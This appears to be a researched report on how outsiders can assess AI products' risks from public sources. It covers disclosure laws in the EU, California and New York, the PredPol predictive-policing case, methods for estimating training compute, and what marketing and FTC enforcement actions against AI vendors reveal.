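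The researchers reject this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

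Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reason to protect sensitive information from an evaluator's contacts even when an employee honestly believes that the evaluator needs it. The public evidence doesn't show what Korbak told METR or what the policy allowed, so it can't establish whether the dismissals were justified.

The dispute matters to anyone who relies on evaluators' reports, because an evaluator with access to a company still depends on its employees to explain the records and mention things the evaluator didn't know to ask about. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, employees may tell evaluators less in future, and readers of the reports won't know what is missing. An evaluator can help by stating who it spoke to, which records it requested and which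 requests the company refused.

### What the law requires, and who gets to see it

The main disclosure laws require developers to publish some information and give the rest to regulators in confidence. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on the most powerful models and the most severe risks. AB 2013, the law that xAI is challenging, applies to generative AI of all sizes but covers only training data.

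| Law | Who must comply | What the public sees | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | A summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request |
| EU AI Act, additional duties | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Nothing further under the Act itself | Serious incidents, and evidence of risk assessment |
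| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Reports on new models; from the larger companies, a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Critical safety incidents, and the larger companies' summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models, from 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
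| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A summary of training data | No separate confidential report |

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes a model's architecture, number of parameters, training method, data, computing power and energy use. This list closely matches what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. But developers have to give the documentation only to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and only when they ask. Companies that build the model into their own products receive a shorter set of documents on its capabilities and limits. A deployer that buys the finished product has no right to either set under this article, so it would have to ask the supplier to pass information on.

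Developers must publish the summary of training content. The Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets and to list the top 10 per cent of internet domains they collected text or images from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. From this an analyst could learn, for example, that a model was trained on a particular medical forum, but not which posts were used. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary for an older model doesn't yet mean that its developer has broken the law.

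The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material or details whose release would weaken a safeguard. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

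Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a much stronger reason to keep accurate records, but they don't entitle outsiders to read those records, because the Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

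California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on the intended uses, supported languages and restrictions of each new model of this size. Those with revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. An event counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the scenarios that worry an ordinary buyer, such as a leaked document or a biased hiring decision, fall far below this threshold.

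The law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An analyst can therefore at least see that the company has information it chose not to publish. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

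SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among the listed recipients.

New York has amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, though its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no compliance to examine yet. Hattingh expects SB 53 and RAISE to survive legal challenges more easily than AB 2013, partly because they address large-scale threats to life and partly because they exempt trade secrets. However, developers can use that exemption to withhold the details a scenario depends on.

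Under the EU, California and New York laws, whether a model is covered depends partly on its training computation, one of the facts that developers most often keep secret. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a company failed to publish a required document or never had to produce one.

### What companies published in 2026

Compliance is easiest to check under AB 2013, because developers must post their summaries on their own websites. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all done so. LawAI, the legal research institute that published Hattingh's commentary, describes the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users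 and synthetic data. A reader can't tell from these groups which data went into which model.

These summaries show only that very general disclosure is harmless, not what would happen if California demanded the names of individual sources. Some commentators nevertheless treat them as evidence against xAI's argument. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic can comply without giving away secrets, xAI should explain why it can't. xAI's motion acknowledges that the company had already posted a limited disclosure that revealed no trade secrets, but xAI worries that the state might find this insufficient and ask for more.

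xAI cited its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* as its disclosure. The document is dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. Its title matches the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, so the company appears to have used one document for both laws. This is evidence that xAI published something on time, but not that it follows the framework. Most of the records that could show whether it does are inside the company.

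Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't, mainly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. The comparison predates the Commission's power to enforce the Act, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a training summary, but generally not whether the AI Office has requested its technical documentation or found it adequate.

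Even if developers fully complied with AB 2013, many scenarios would remain incomplete. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, whether the data contain personal information and when the developer collected them. It doesn't list the mix of languages, so the city council would still have to test its chatbot in Somali. The woman who asked for her conversation to be deleted could learn that the company's training data include personal information, but not whether the company removed hers.

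How much detail the state can demand is still in dispute. xAI appealed against Bernal's ruling. At a hearing on 18 November 2026, one of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to require information ends. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, and AB 2013 remained in force.

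## What can academic papers reveal about a commercial system?

An outsider can learn from a technical paper how a system turns data into results, what its developers built it to do, and how they tested it. These facts are often enough to work out a likely failure before anyone has seen the product in use. They are weaker evidence about the commercial product, because the developer may have changed the design since publication and customers may use the product in ways the paper didn't cover.

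PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, is a useful case because outsiders were eventually able to examine its output. Its founders published the algorithm, two researchers used it to build a risk scenario in 2016, and in 2021 journalists analysed millions of predictions that the company had left on an unsecured server.

### How PredPol's algorithm works

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the algorithm and reports tests of it with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of the paper's authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded the company.

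They adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. One earthquake makes another more likely for a while, and some crimes follow the same pattern, since a street that has just had a burglary is more likely than usual to have another. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres across and calculates a rate of crime for each:

predicted rate = background rate + a temporary increase for every earlier crime in the box

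In symbols, λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)). Here μₙ is the background rate of box n, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of police records. The tᵢ are the times of earlier crimes in that box, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast this effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day (all invented numbers). A burglary immediately adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the rate, which triples it. Half of the increase has gone after a week, and almost all of it after a month. But the burglary stays in the records used to calculate the background rate for a year, so it keeps a small influence for that long.

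In this version, a crime raises the predicted rate only in its own box. In an earlier model that Brantingham helped develop, the risk also spread to neighbouring houses, as Johnson, McKenzie and Wong explain in *Predictive Policing* (2024), a survey of the mathematics.

In Los Angeles the software ranked the boxes every day and put the top 20 for each shift on a map, and officers went to them when they had time to spare. An analyst who knew only this much could already list several things that might go wrong:

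| Kind of fact | What the founders published | Failure it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A year of crimes in police records | Places where police or residents record more crime get more patrols, whatever the true rate |
| Design | No variable for where officers have been | Crimes that officers find on extra patrols count as new evidence of risk |
| Objective | Pick the 20 boxes with the highest predicted rate | A small difference in the records decides which street gets the patrols |
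| Tests | In Los Angeles, burglary, car theft and theft from cars | The Los Angeles results may not hold for assaults or drug offences, or in a small town |

The founders saw the second problem too. They suggested that later models might include patrol times and locations.

The paper also includes enough data to calculate how often a predicted box contained a crime. Its headline result is that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, on days when officers weren't using the algorithm's map, 46 of 986 crimes fell inside its boxes. The algorithm marked 40 boxes a day for 117 days, about 4,680 in all, so only about one box in a hundred contained a crime. The founders didn't report this figure, which would probably be more useful than the comparison with analysts to a police chief deciding whether to send a car to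 a box.

### The Oakland scenario

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, asked what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used the published algorithm to predict drug crime. They chose drug crime because they could estimate its true distribution without police records. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area took illegal drugs.

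Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and the neighbourhood around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it picked each part of the city. Black people would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

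In this first simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols don't affect how much crime the police record. They dropped that assumption in a second simulation, where officers recorded 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm used those records the next day. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted places widened steadily.

One objection is that PredPol's customers weren't supposed to predict drug crime. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler replied that most systems of this kind use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. They argued that any feedback loop would lead officers towards places where residents are calling for help. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, later told The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, that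 the company advised police not to predict drug offences because officers have so much discretion over them.

Johnson and colleagues use a simple model by Danielle Ensign and others to explain why the choice of input matters so much to the feedback loop. An urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another. The police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, the police never learn this, and a department that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones will, on average, keep sending 60 per cent of its patrols to the red neighbourhood. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, the police eventually send almost all their patrols there.

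This assumes that the police learn of a crime only by being there. That is roughly true of drug possession but not of car theft, because victims in the other neighbourhood still report it when no officer is near. So the runaway loop is much more plausible for drug crime than for the crimes in the Los Angeles trial.

Victims' reports are also biased, however. Johnson and colleagues describe a study of Bogotá in which districts that reported a larger share of their crimes got more predicted hotspots than their actual crime justified. In the US, federal surveys have repeatedly found that white victims of violent crime are less likely to tell the police than Black or Latino victims. Leaving out drug offences makes the Oakland scenario less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

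### What the founders found in Los Angeles and Indianapolis

The founders did their own research on racial bias. Brantingham and colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles trial, in which officers carried the algorithm's map on some days and a police analyst's map on others, without knowing which one they had. The researchers found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between the two sets of days. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66 per cent of those arrested on analyst days and 67 per cent on algorithm days.

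Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division, but so did recorded crime. Johnson and colleagues object that some groups were too small for the test to detect a difference. In the Foothill division's boxes, for example, arrests of Black people rose from 2 to 9.

A larger problem is that the study compares the algorithm only with the analysts. If the analysts were already sending officers to Black neighbourhoods too often, an algorithm that did the same would pass. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether the arrests themselves were biased, and warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if police apply the method to discretionary crimes or arrests, which is close to what Lum and Isaac had tested.

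In the same paper, Brantingham and colleagues concede that the original trial's estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Mohler and colleagues had estimated that, at average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4 per cent when officers used the algorithm's map, compared with no directed patrols. With the analysts' maps, the fall was about 3.5 per cent and not statistically significant. The 7.4 per cent is often misread as a significant improvement over the analysts, including by CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime programmes.

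In Indianapolis the founders did find a racial disparity. Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018), applied a related model to the city's records of assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Hispanic residents would have received two to four times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. (The Markup's news story calls this "up to 400 percent more", which would mean five times as much.)

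The researchers also tried a version that penalised the model for unequal patrols. It nearly closed the gap, but the original captured between 1.3 and 3.5 times as much crime in the same area. They left open which version was fairer. If the disparity came from biased policing, the adjustment would correct it, but if those neighbourhoods really had more crime, it would take protection away from the people living there.

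This was the most useful paper available to someone assessing PredPol in 2018. The founders had objected to the Oakland study's use of drug crime, and this paper found a disparity without it. But police departments are unlikely to have known about the paper, because the researchers presented it at an engineering conference and the company didn't give it to customers. Two of the researchers were PredPol co-founders and board members, but MacDonald said the company didn't share the paper because it was "an academic study conducted independently of PredPol".

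### Checking the scenario against 5.9 million predictions

In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo published the first independent analysis of PredPol's actual predictions. Gizmodo had found the predictions on an open cloud server linked from the Los Angeles police website. After removing foreign customers, short trials and predictions outside contract dates, the journalists had 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021.

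They matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the 5 per cent of block groups that had the most predictions to the rest of the jurisdiction. In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 places. In Salisbury, Maryland, Black residents made up about 26 per cent of the typical block group and 51 per cent of the most-targeted ones.

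The pattern was common but often weak. Across the 38 places, the median correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of an area's population was only 0.16, and for the white share it was −0.26. Block groups are much bigger than prediction boxes, which probably hides some of the disparity. In 36 of 46 mostly white block groups with stable populations, the predictions fell most often on the blocks with more Black or Latino residents.

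The analysis also found that four of the 38 agencies had used PredPol to predict drug crimes, the supposedly wrong input in the Oakland study. The four were Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California. MacDonald said that adding such crimes was up to the police. Piscataway's police chief didn't recall being advised against it.

However, Boone County and Piscataway are also among ten places where The Markup did not find the general pattern of race and income. Many of Piscataway's predictions were for drink-driving and traffic offences on main roads. Most of the places that did show the pattern weren't using the software to predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac were right about where the software would send patrols, but the leak doesn't show that drug records were the reason.

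| Step in the 2016 scenario | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Police use the software to predict drug crime | Four of 38 agencies did | Confirmed, but uncommon |
| The software directs patrols disproportionately to Black and poor areas | Most of the 38 places, usually for other crimes | Confirmed |
| Those areas get more patrols than their true level of crime justifies | No local measure of unreported burglary or assault | Not tested |
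| Officers go where the software directs them | Almost no agency released the records; Los Angeles officers stayed under a minute at most locations | Mostly not tested |
| Extra patrols find more crime, which raises later predictions | Would need records of patrols | Not tested |
| Residents face more arrests as a result | No agency could name an arrest that a prediction had caused | Not established |

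MacDonald said the software targeted some areas most because people there reported more crime. The leaked data contain only predictions, so they can't refute this. The Markup also obtained arrest records from 11 agencies and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. This could mean that predictions don't lead to arrests, or that officers ignored them.

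### Plainfield

The journalists later returned to Plainfield, New Jersey, the one place that had supplied enough patrol records to test accuracy. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions there matched a crime that someone later reported to the police, a success rate below half a per cent. The rate for burglary was 0.1 per cent.

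In The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), the journalists used generous criteria to judge the predictions. They enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet and counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the right type occurred there at any time during a shift of more than 11 hours. They left out the boxes that officers had visited, in case the visit had prevented a crime. There were only 129 of these, and Plainfield's police said the visits were coincidences because they had never used the software to direct patrols.

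Still, the figure makes the algorithm look worse than it was. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in that period. Even if each had fallen inside a different box, the success rate would have been only 1.4 per cent. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of the 336, or 10 per cent. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

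In 2015, an analyst could have expected roughly this result. The rate in the founders' Los Angeles trial was about one box in a hundred, and it was likely to be lower in a smaller place with less crime. The company warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well in communities with little crime.

Plainfield is also the clearest case of the Oakland scenario stopping before its last step. The police there paid $20,500 for the first year and largely ignored the product, so the likely harm was wasted money. The journalists had to ask the police to learn this, since neither the algorithm nor the leaked predictions could have revealed it.

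### Estimating a number the developer withholds

Papers can also help an outsider calculate figures that a developer hasn't published. The most useful is the amount of computation used to train a model, which the outsider can compare with the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

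The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) are needed to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Meta published both inputs for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold and matches the total Meta reported.

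The formula greatly overestimates training compute if it counts all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses the 37 billion and gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold. Using all 671 billion gives 6 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put the model far above it.

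If a developer withholds the parameters or the tokens, the hardware offers another route:

training computation ≈ number of chips × training time × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

Writer's 1,024 Nvidia chips, for instance, ran for 74 days, or about 6.5 billion chip-seconds. Assuming they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, the total is around 8 × 10²³ operations if they were A100s, which can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and about 2.6 × 10²⁴ if they were the newer H100s, which are roughly three times faster. Both totals are below the threshold, so an analyst doesn't need to know which chip Writer used.

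Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, uses both methods and publishes estimates for hundreds of models. OpenAI has never disclosed the inputs for GPT-4, so Epoch AI had to rely on outside reports that about 25,000 A100s ran for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their top speed. That works out at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 is therefore probably above the EU's threshold, though it would fall below if the true figure were less than half the estimate.

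When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training computation by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose computation it knows. This is the least reliable method because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same computation, for example by training a small model on the answers of a larger one.

This kind of estimate helps an outsider judge which legal duties a developer probably has, and therefore which documents should exist, but it is little help in working out how the model might hurt someone.

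### How the product can differ from the paper

Developers often change a system between writing about it and selling it. OpenAI's paper on Codex notes that GitHub Copilot runs on a distinct production version of the model, so the paper's test score does not measure Copilot's performance. The Indianapolis study has the same limitation. Even its unadjusted model used the number of residents of each race as an input, whereas PredPol says its product uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The study is good evidence that this family of models can produce a disparity, but its exact ratios may not apply to the product.

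Customers also change the product. Police departments chose which crimes PredPol predicted and how many shifts it covered. Grass Valley, California, combined assaults and weapons offences with commercial burglaries and car accidents in a single prediction. According to the company, Jacksonville, Texas, set up too many shifts and so received repeat predictions. PredPol predicted assaults at one housing complex there 3,276 times in 614 days. An analyst would not have found these settings in any academic paper, but might find them in a contract or through a records request.

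Developers also choose what to publish, and this affects which products attract criticism. Lum and Isaac could test PredPol because the company, unlike most of its competitors, had published its algorithm in a peer-reviewed journal. Researchers who study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, have had to reconstruct its formula and still argue about the result. A police department comparing suppliers in 2017 would have found a well-known study of racial bias in PredPol and might have found nothing similar about a rival, but this would not have been a good reason to think the rival's product was fairer.

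## What can marketing and product documentation be trusted to show?

Marketing is usually reliable about who a product is for, where people will use it, what data goes in, how much it does without human help, and how many customers have bought it. The company is selling these things, and a buyer would soon notice if the claims were wrong. Marketing is much less reliable about accuracy, fairness and safety, which a buyer can rarely check before paying.

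Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering schools, hospitals and stadiums. It advertised that people could walk through without emptying their pockets, and that customers could cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors. These claims are enough to start a risk scenario in which a school buys the scanners, employs fewer guards, and relies on the machine to stop a student with a knife.

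Evolv's advertising was poor evidence of whether its scanners would detect weapons. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners detected all weapons. According to the complaint, they missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student.

### What suppliers of hiring tests put on their websites

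Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied the public claims of companies that sell automated tests of job applicants. They started with 322 recruitment companies and kept the 18 that had English websites and clearly used predictive technology to screen applicants. In April 2019 they searched each website exhaustively, including its reports and webinars. They didn't ask for product demonstrations, because they wanted only information that anyone could get.

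The websites contained much more about what the tests were than about whether they worked. All 18 showed what kind of test the company sold, such as a questionnaire, a game or a video interview that software analyses. Fifteen showed how the company adapted the test to each employer. Only five had anything on validation, meaning evidence that people who score well also do the job well, and two of those five merely claimed to have it. Disclosure across the industry was probably worse, because the 18 exclude five other companies whose websites were too vague to classify.

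Fifteen companies mentioned bias, though sometimes they meant the bias of human interviewers. Seven discussed legal compliance or unequal results in their own tests. Three of the seven cited the "4/5 rule", a US rule of thumb under which an employer may be at legal risk if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women pass, for example, the ratio is 0.7 and the test breaks the rule.

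A useless test can satisfy this rule. If a computer picked applicants at random, men and women would pass at about the same rate, but the employer would learn nothing about who could do the job. A test described as "unbiased" in this sense may therefore still unfairly reject good applicants.

Sales material can also reveal a risk that the company presents as an advantage. Good & Co., one of the 18, invited employers to "[r]eplicate your top performers". Eight of the companies built tests from data on the employer's own past and current staff. An analyst can use the sales pitch alone to write a scenario in which managers at a firm have always rated men more generously, so a test built this way may learn to favor applicants who resemble those men.

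Raghavan and colleagues didn't test any of the products and acknowledge that companies may do more checking than they publish. Their study shows how rarely companies publicly supported their claims, but not how many of those claims were false.

### Statements against interest

A company has good reason to exaggerate its product's strengths and little reason to invent weaknesses, so an analyst should generally give more weight to statements that make the product harder to sell.

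In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. According to the FTC, Evolv said that the scanners would still miss some knives and give more false alarms, and that customers might need extra staff. That statement is better evidence about staffing than the advertised 70 per cent saving. Officials at the school where the stabbing happened had already tried raising the sensitivity, and got a false alarm rate of 50 per cent. If that means half of the students with nothing dangerous set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 would have to check about 500 students every morning.

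The same rule helps when two documents from one company conflict. Suppose the sales page for a chatbot shows a nurse asking it about a drug dose, while the terms of use forbid medical use. The sales page is good evidence that nurses will ask the chatbot about doses. The ban suggests the company doesn't want to be responsible for the answers. The ban is a weak mitigation unless the company enforces it, for example by blocking questions about doses.

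General disclaimers deserve less weight than specific admissions. A company loses few sales by warning that "outputs may be inaccurate" and gains some protection in court, so the warning isn't really against its interest. Evolv's statement about knives is more useful because it names a particular failure that a school would care about.

Companies' descriptions of their own mitigations, by contrast, warrant skepticism, since safeguards help sell the product. Sherman and Eisenberg included every mitigation that developers described, but stressed that mitigations can reduce a risk without eliminating it.

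### What each kind of document shows

Different product documents tend to reveal different parts of a scenario. The scenarios in this table are invented.

| Document | What it usually shows | A scenario it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Sales page | Intended users, the setting, and which human work the product replaces | A school dismisses guards, and nobody is free to search the bags that a scanner flags |
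| Manual | Settings, known failures and what staff must do | Guards get so many false alarms that they start waving people through |
| API reference (instructions for programmers who connect their software to the product) | Exact inputs and outputs, and which thresholds the customer sets | A shop accepts weak matches from a face recognition tool, and a guard detains the wrong person |
| Terms of use | Forbidden uses, and who is liable | A clinic ignores a ban on medical use, and an injured patient can't get compensation from the developer |
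| Privacy policy | What data the company collects, how long it keeps them and who receives them | A rejected applicant's interview video stays on file for years, and a hacker steals it |
| Change log | When the company changed features or models | An update lets an assistant send emails by itself, and a confidential draft goes out unread |
| Patent | Methods the company has considered | A camera supplier adds mood detection, and shop staff follow customers it labels as angry |
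| Procurement contract | The buyer, price, duration and options chosen | A city finds that a product doesn't work but must pay for it for three more years |
| Securities filing | Revenue, major customers and legal disputes | A supplier loses its main customer and closes, and hospitals stop getting security updates |

API references and manuals are often the best documents for learning how a product works, because customers need accurate instructions to use it. They describe what customers can do with the product but don't show what any particular customer has done.

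Patents are weak evidence about a product on sale, since companies patent many methods they never use. A camera supplier's patent for mood detection is a reason to ask whether its cameras have the feature, but not to assume that they do.

A contract can show how hard it would be to stop using a product. In 2024 Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal for Evolv's scanners while the FTC was investigating the company's marketing, according to the trade publication Government Technology. A school that discovers a problem in the first year of such a deal may keep the scanners because it has already committed the money.

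Securities filings are fairly reliable about revenue and customers because investors can sue over false figures. Their lists of business risks are less informative because lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of, to protect the company if one occurs. A specific risk that appears for the first time deserves more attention than one the company has repeated for years.

Terms of use often contain limits that the sales page leaves out. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI systems that companies design to pursue aims their users wouldn't expect. The lawyer DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that a company could avoid deceiving people by disclosing such a design clearly, but not by burying it in the terms of service. An analyst should still read the terms, because a disclosure that fails to inform ordinary users may contain the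 details a scenario needs.

### The FTC's cases against AI companies

The FTC can demand internal records, so its complaints sometimes reveal facts that outsiders couldn't have found. All five cases below were settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company and year of complaint | What it advertised | What the FTC alleged | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, 2024 | Scanners that detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | They missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops and water bottles | A ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
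| IntelliVision, 2024 | Face recognition with no gender or racial bias, trained on millions of faces | The company lacked evidence on bias and used images of about 100,000 people | A ban on claims of accuracy or lack of bias without reliable testing |
| Workado, 2025 | A detector of AI-written text that is 98 per cent accurate | It was 53 per cent accurate on general text | A ban on accuracy claims without reliable evidence, and a duty to notify customers |
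| Air AI, 2025 | AI services that would earn buyers substantial income, with refund guarantees | The earnings and refund claims were false | A ban on selling business opportunities, and an $18 million judgment, largely suspended |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms, 2026 | Advertising based on conversations overheard by smart devices | The service never listened to anyone | Payments of $930,000 in total |

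Workado's case shows why an accuracy figure is of little use without a description of the test. The company claimed 98 per cent accuracy on all types of AI-generated text, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. But the FTC alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model to work only on academic writing. The tool may well do better on student essays, but for a magazine editor deciding whether to pay a freelancer, it would have been about as accurate as chance.

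The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's claim about its training data was also false, though it seems like a plain description of how the company built the product. The company had used software to create variants of its images of 100,000 people, which added pictures but no new people. A large number of faces is a selling point because it suggests that the software will work on everyone, so an analyst should treat it as cautiously as a claim about accuracy. Buyers could also have checked IntelliVision's performance. *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, points out that test results from the US standards agency NIST undermined the company's claims.

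Cox Media Group's marketing misled readers about the product's basic function. An analyst who believed it might have written a scenario in which a woman tells a friend at home that she is pregnant, her phone picks up the conversation, and an advertiser learns of the pregnancy before her family does. According to the FTC, the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup and didn't place the advertisements accurately. The more likely victims were small businesses that overpaid. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their AI can do, and an analyst who believes them may exaggerate the risks.

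The privacy scenario would still have been useful as a legal warning. The FTC said the companies would have broken the law even if the service had worked as advertised (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims*, 2026).

After its settlement, Evolv stressed that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to the BBC. The case was about advertising, and a scanner can be useful without detecting every weapon, but the complaint cited specific failures in schools. The BBC had also found that Evolv falsely claimed the UK government had tested and approved its technology.

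Most schools stayed with Evolv after the settlement, and customers reported high satisfaction and successful detections, according to NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*. This is weak evidence about missed weapons, because a school usually won't know that the scanner missed a knife unless someone uses it.

The threat of a penalty is also a weak reason to trust an advertisement. The FTC accused Air AI of taking millions of dollars from customers, but the company's operators will pay only $50,000 of the $18 million judgment because they can't afford the rest, according to CFO Dive. These cases also can't show how common false claims are, since the FTC chooses which companies to pursue.

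The FTC has also become less willing to act against products that people might misuse. In 2024 it issued an order restricting Rytr, an AI writing service, because customers could use it to generate fake reviews. It set the order aside in December 2025, after the Trump administration told agencies to remove burdens on AI innovation. DiResta explains that the agency no longer thinks a product breaks the law just because someone could misuse it. An analyst has no reason to drop the fake-review scenario, because the FTC's new view of Rytr's legal responsibility doesn't make fake reviews any less likely.

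### EPIC's complaint about HireVue

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, asked the FTC to investigate HireVue, which sells software for video interviews. Applicants record their answers, and the software can score them for the employer. EPIC based much of its complaint on HireVue's public statements. *In re HireVue*, EPIC's summary of the complaint, quotes the company as collecting "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview. HireVue said that facial expressions determined 10 to 30 per cent of an applicant's score and that it built its models from data on employers' top performers.

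EPIC inferred from these statements that the software could repeat past bias in hiring, and that applicants couldn't understand or challenge a score that might keep them from getting a job. HireVue's material was good evidence that the software analysed faces, because the company was selling that feature. The material couldn't show whether the scores were biased, and EPIC had no test results to settle the question.

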